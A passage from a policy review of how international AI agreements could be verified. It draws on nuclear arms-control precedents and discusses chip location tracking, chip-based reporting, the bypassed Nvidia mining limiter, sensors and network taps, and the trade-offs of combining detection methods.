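The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which is arguably more sensitive information than the location of a data center. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, and Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. States have also accepted strict inspections gradually in the past. The IAEA's system began with research reactors, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their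 long-range ones.

Baker therefore expresses "qualified optimism", on two conditions. Engineers must develop affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing their users' secrets, and states must set up an early, incomplete system that they can expand when the political will appears. The nuclear record supports the second condition well but offers little guidance on the first because, as Baker acknowledges, nuclear inspectors never had to verify what a computer was doing.

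Under the IAEA's original agreements, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to places that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, many states signed Additional Protocols that give the IAEA access to almost any location. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, but calls them nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. Inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies for most of their tips on where to look.

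An AI agreement that covered only declared data centers would repeat the mistake of early nuclear inspections, which focused on declared sites. States might also have less time to correct the mistake. They discovered Iraq's nuclear programme before it had produced a weapon and then spent years improving the rules, but a secret training run could finish before anyone noticed it.

*Governing dual-use technologies* draws its lessons from a wider set of agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a biological weapons programme that began in 1973 and had more than 50,000 employees. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. This supports the paper's main conclusion that an agreement needs verification. It also gives less reason to hope, as discussed earlier,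 that a large secret AI project would soon produce an informant.

Wasil and coauthors also warn that agreements have to keep up with technology. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, update their lists of restricted goods by consensus, and Russia has used this rule to obstruct changes. The same rule would be especially harmful in an AI agreement, because the parties would need to keep lowering its compute threshold. Wasil and coauthors suggest giving states a reason to join and stay by sharing the benefits of safe AI, much as the IAEA helps its members with civilian nuclear energy.

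### Access also exposes secrets

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which would have required intrusive inspections.

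Daley connects this episode to an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other, and for some weapons there may be no such level.

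AI could make the conflict worse. Inspectors can't take a missile by looking at it, but reading a valuable algorithm may teach them all that a rival needs to copy it. Daley adds that better AI analysis would let inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets from the same records. Better detection could therefore make an agreement harder to keep, because the inspected state would want to disclose less, while opponents of the agreement in the other country could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more disclosure.

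Concerns about commercial secrets can also block inspections. According to *Governing dual-use technologies*, they were one reason the United States rejected proposed verification rules for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The American ambassador also objected that a violator could still hide significant work in facilities it did not have to declare.

Nuclear negotiators dealt with part of this problem by limiting what inspectors could see. Besides the covers on reentry vehicles, Baker lists escorts, checks on inspectors' equipment and cameras that send no live pictures. Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might have enough access to rule out a forbidden training run but not enough to see exactly what tasks the chips perform. Covers work on missiles because inspectors only need to count the reentry vehicles, but verifying a rule about computation requires some way to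 check the work itself and report only whether it was allowed.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack and colleagues, proposes doing this with special-purpose verification hardware that operators would install in their data centers. The parties would also create a separate data center that both sides had verified, where computers could check confidential information without revealing it to the other side. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify.

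The forecast is more persuasive because its assumptions are pessimistic. Harack and colleagues assume, for instance, that developers can spread training across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. Under the proposal, each government would still have to trust equipment that its rival also handles. Inspectors would have to check that equipment in a great many places, because small sites would count too.

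Researchers from the US and China have begun to work on verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) explore how to turn broad goals for AI governance into specific claims that the other side can check. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary. They say that the methods differ in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing.

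The two governments can discuss such arrangements in the AI talks that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips and military uses leaves these talks vulnerable to disputes over access and verification.

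## Methods built into chips, and the argument for combining methods

Wasil and colleagues propose two verification methods built into chips, location tracking and chip-based reporting. If governments could verify a chip's location and activity through the chip itself, they would need far fewer visits from foreign inspectors.

### How a chip could prove its location

Every chip above a certain computing power would carry a unique identifier and a secure tracking feature in its hardware. The survey's precedents are the tracking of nuclear material and a US law meant to make each package of prescription drugs electronically traceable. Unlike a drug package, which companies record as it changes hands, a tracked chip would have to keep reporting from inside a building that belongs to the suspected violator.

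Wasil and colleagues do not explain how the chip would establish its location, but Scher and Thiergart describe one way, timing the chip's replies to servers around the world. The chip signs each reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, so that the server knows which chip has answered. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a signed reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 600 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Replies to other servers narrow the area further. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying a reply, but cannot make it seem nearer than it is.

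This method gives only a rough location, which may suit a government that does not want to reveal exactly where its chips are. Its weak point is the private key, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. The survey lists modifying the chip's hardware and faking its location as two ways to evade tracking.

### How a chip could report its use

With chip-based reporting, the chip or a device next to it, such as a networking card, would detect a forbidden use and send an alert. Wasil and colleagues would put this check in the firmware and drivers. Firmware is software stored on the device itself, often in a form that users cannot rewrite. A driver is a program that lets a computer's operating system communicate with the device. AI developers could easily remove a check from higher-level software, which they write and replace all the time. The chip maker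 usually writes the firmware and drivers, and far fewer people can change them.

The survey suggests that connecting too many chips together, or running an operation that a chip is not authorised to perform, could trigger a report.

The number of connected chips seems the more practical trigger, because the size of a training run can't be measured from a single chip. In a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, each chip performs about 10^21 operations, and a chip that serves users may perform just as many in the same month. But a limit on connections can miss a run spread over many small groups of chips. The survey lists "sophisticated distributed training techniques" as one of two ways to evade reporting, along with modifying the firmware and drivers.

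Chips that report violations also need an outside connection. Without one, a lack of alerts could mean either that the chips are complying with the rules or that their alerts cannot get out of the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, discusses a stricter design in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a new licence. A hidden data center would then soon become useless. However, whoever issues the licences could also disable another country's lawful data centers, so Baker's team suggests requiring several parties to approve any such step.

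Neither method covers chips already sold. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding the features to old chips or gradually phasing those chips out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world has about 20 million leading AI chips by the count cited earlier. Scher and Thiergart expect that even if every new chip had the features, it would take more than a year for new chips to make up a large share of the total.

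### What happened to Nvidia's mining limiter

The closest precedent the survey gives for chip-based reporting is Lite Hash Rate, a feature Nvidia added to many of its gaming cards in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners were buying the cards in large numbers, and Nvidia wanted more to go to gamers. The firmware and drivers detected Ethereum mining and slowed it down. Wasil and colleagues write that similar strategies could be developed to report unauthorised AI training.

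The limiter reported to nobody, so it is a precedent for detecting a forbidden use but not for sending a trustworthy alert.

Nvidia's mining limiter also failed, because by May 2022 a mining-software company had fully bypassed it on most cards, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* and Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. The survey, published more than two years later, does not mention the bypass. Nvidia had also once accidentally released a driver that restored full mining speed for everyone who installed it.

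Chip-based reporting may still be possible despite this failure. Nvidia designed the limiter to influence a consumer market, not to resist a government, and at least two cards with a newer version still resisted the bypass when Cibean wrote. But the limiter had an easier task than chips would have under a treaty. It had to recognise one well-known calculation, while AI training takes many forms and uses much of the same arithmetic as lawful work. The people who defeated it wanted to earn more from mining and needed about a year, whereas a state that wanted a secret AI programme could spend billions.

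### Law and products in 2026

The United States may soon require location checks by law. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect AI chips that smugglers divert to China. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.

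As Rehman reads the bill, any one of several options would be enough, including inspections, statements by companies and timed signals from the chip, so the bill would not necessarily lead to chips that track themselves. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived.

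Leaders in Congress plan to attach the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. Beijing protested the plan in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December the final text had not appeared and the bill was not yet law.

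Whether Nvidia could comply is in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence software might serve as a starting point. The magazine asked the company about it in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

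Even if Foster is right, a feature good enough to catch smugglers may not be good enough for a treaty. An export law protects the interests of the country whose companies design the chips, but a treaty would require China to trust an American design and the United States to trust Chinese chips.

Secure reporting is further from use. Several companies, including Nvidia, Google and Huawei, have built or announced a feature called Confidential Computing. It lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's secrets, and the chip signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. The feature could one day let a chip certify which code and data produced a model, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, attackers could probably break current versions. Researchers found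 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024 alone. In March 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a plain-language guide to Scher and Thiergart's report, warned that current chips are not designed to protect their private keys from a well-resourced attacker.

### Checking chips that nobody trusts

Baker and colleagues think that security features inside AI chips would give inspectors the clearest view of the computation but be unusually hard to secure. The chip has to be both fast and secure, and customers pay for speed. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. In an agreement between rivals, one side may also have designed or made the chips that the other side has to trust.

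The team therefore proposes separate devices that operators could add to chips they already own. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between parts of a data center. Other sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. These devices would be simpler than AI chips, and both sides could examine their design and take apart a sample of them.

In outline, a check using the sensors would begin with the operator declaring every large job and keeping records of it, including intermediate results. Verifiers would rerun random pieces of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results did not match, the declaration would probably be false. The verifiers would then estimate the chips' total work from the sensor readings and subtract the declared work. A large remainder would suggest a secret job.

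A violator could hide computation within the estimate's margin of error. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifiers can't account for 10% of them, the missing 720,000 chip-hours amount to about 10^24 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier. At that rate, a violator could reach the limit in the draft treaty discussed above in one month, and 10^25 FLOP in about ten. Baker's team therefore recommends these devices for agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computation.

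They would also be a large undertaking. Precise measurements might require millions of sensors, one for every chip. Taps that capture all the traffic between chips would require changing networking hardware that chip makers keep secret or package with the chip. Several of the methods for analysing the data are not fully developed yet.

Scher and Thiergart start with a simpler approach, in which states would register their AI chips and inspectors would count a random sample and install cameras to check that the chips stayed in place. This would be politically difficult, but it needs no new technology. In November 2024, they expected secure location checks on new chips to be at least two years away.

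For existing chips, Wasil and coauthors suggest a small secure processor, sealed in a case with the AI chip, that would report the chip's location. If someone tampered with the case, it could destroy the chip. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and production and installation another year. Installation is difficult because workers need access to each chip, which means someone has to find the existing chips first.

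Another of their proposals would limit what chips can do together, without anyone inspecting the code they run. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run.

### The "Swiss cheese" argument

Wasil and colleagues argue for using several of the ten methods together because each has known weaknesses. They assume that different methods have different gaps. If so, a combination should detect violations that a single method would miss.

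The survey supports the second premise with a table that pairs each method's weaknesses with other methods that could compensate. A satellite may miss an underground data center, but the center still needs power, so energy monitoring might find it. Customs records do not show chips a country makes for itself, but inspectors at its chip factories could check how many it produces. An automatic report from a chip may be a false alarm, and an inspection can check whether it is.

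Some pairings are less convincing. The table lists satellite images as a more precise way to track chips, but a satellite can at best confirm that there is a building at a chip's reported location.

A second chart ranks the methods by how much research they still need. Whistleblowers, customs data, financial intelligence and remote sensing need the least, since governments already use them for other purposes. Inspections still lack standards, although the expertise exists, and there has been little work on connecting energy data to AI training. Location tracking and chip-based reporting need the most research because they require new hardware.

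The methods that are ready now are mainly useful for finding buildings, chips and payments. Even inspectors probably need trustworthy chip logs to detect a forbidden training run in a declared data center. A government that combined every method available today would therefore have many ways to look for a hidden site but few ways to check how a known site is being used.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also argues that a violator will target the weakest check. Verifiers have to check that declarations are true, that the declared work is allowed, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A violator needs to get past only one of these checks. If verifiers have a 90% chance of finding a hidden data center but only a 10% chance of detecting a secret job in a known one, a sensible violator will use the known one, so adding another satellite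 to search for hidden data centers will not help.

For this reason, Baker's team defines a "layer" as a set of similar methods that covers all four checks. Their six layers are features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images, inspections for hidden sites and financial audits are only supplements, because a determined state could get around them or because they cover too little.

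The same report also gives a good reason to combine methods, which is that trying to avoid one can make a violator more visible to another. A state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could reveal the project. Similarly, many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about a secret change to a chip's design, and they could also come forward.

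### What happens when the methods fail together

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second premise. Suppose that five independent methods each have a 30% chance of detecting a large illegal site. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 83%.

Suppose the violator instead builds a small site, which leaves fewer traces of every kind. If this reduces each method's chance of detecting it to 5%, the combined chance is only 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The methods are still independent at any given size, but a small site weakens all of them at once.

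More methods also produce more false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 2% of lawful sites a year, five methods together would wrongly flag 9.6%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. That would mean about 32 to 127 false alarms a year, compared with New START's annual quota of 18 inspections.

Verifiers could reduce the number by acting only when at least two methods agree. The table shows the downside, using the same invented numbers and 1,325 lawful sites.

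| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of detecting a large site | Chance of detecting a small site | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one method flags the site | 83% | 23% | 127 |
| At least two methods flag the site | 47% | 2% | 5 |

Requiring two methods to flag the same site keeps the number of alarms manageable but almost guarantees that a small site will go undetected. It would be better to respond to a single alarm with a step that takes less work than an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission like those in arms control. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could investigate the site more closely, then ask for more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case demand that the operator switch off its computers during the investigation. This procedure would let verifiers follow up many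 weak signals.

### How the survey compares with seven other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the survey with seven other proposals and mark which kinds of measure each contains. They divide the measures into three groups: those that prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, those that keep new chips under control, and those that find hidden sites.

Eight of the survey's ten marks are for tracing chips or finding hidden sites. Only one other proposal has a mark for financial intelligence, and only one other has a mark for detecting illegal chip trade. For finding hidden sites, three of the other proposals cover fewer measures and four cover more, so the survey stands out more for its emphasis than for the number of measures it covers.

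Koopmanschap and Barten give the survey only two marks for checking what monitored chips do, one for on-site inspectors and one for challenge inspections. They give it no mark for checks inside the chip, although chip-based reporting is plainly such a check and arguably should have earned one. The marks show only whether a proposal includes a measure, not how well the measure would work.

Later proposals fill some important gaps in the survey. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Scher and Thiergart's report and the draft treaty all include rerunning declared work. These three and the Oxford report include monitoring devices outside the chip. Six of the other seven proposals call for tracking chips from production, but the survey mentions only that location tracking could begin during a factory inspection.

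Production tracking may be the most valuable of these additions because it makes the search for hidden sites easier. Almost all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if verifiers could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Without production tracking, a violator could keep adding chips to a hidden site, so verifiers would have to keep searching.
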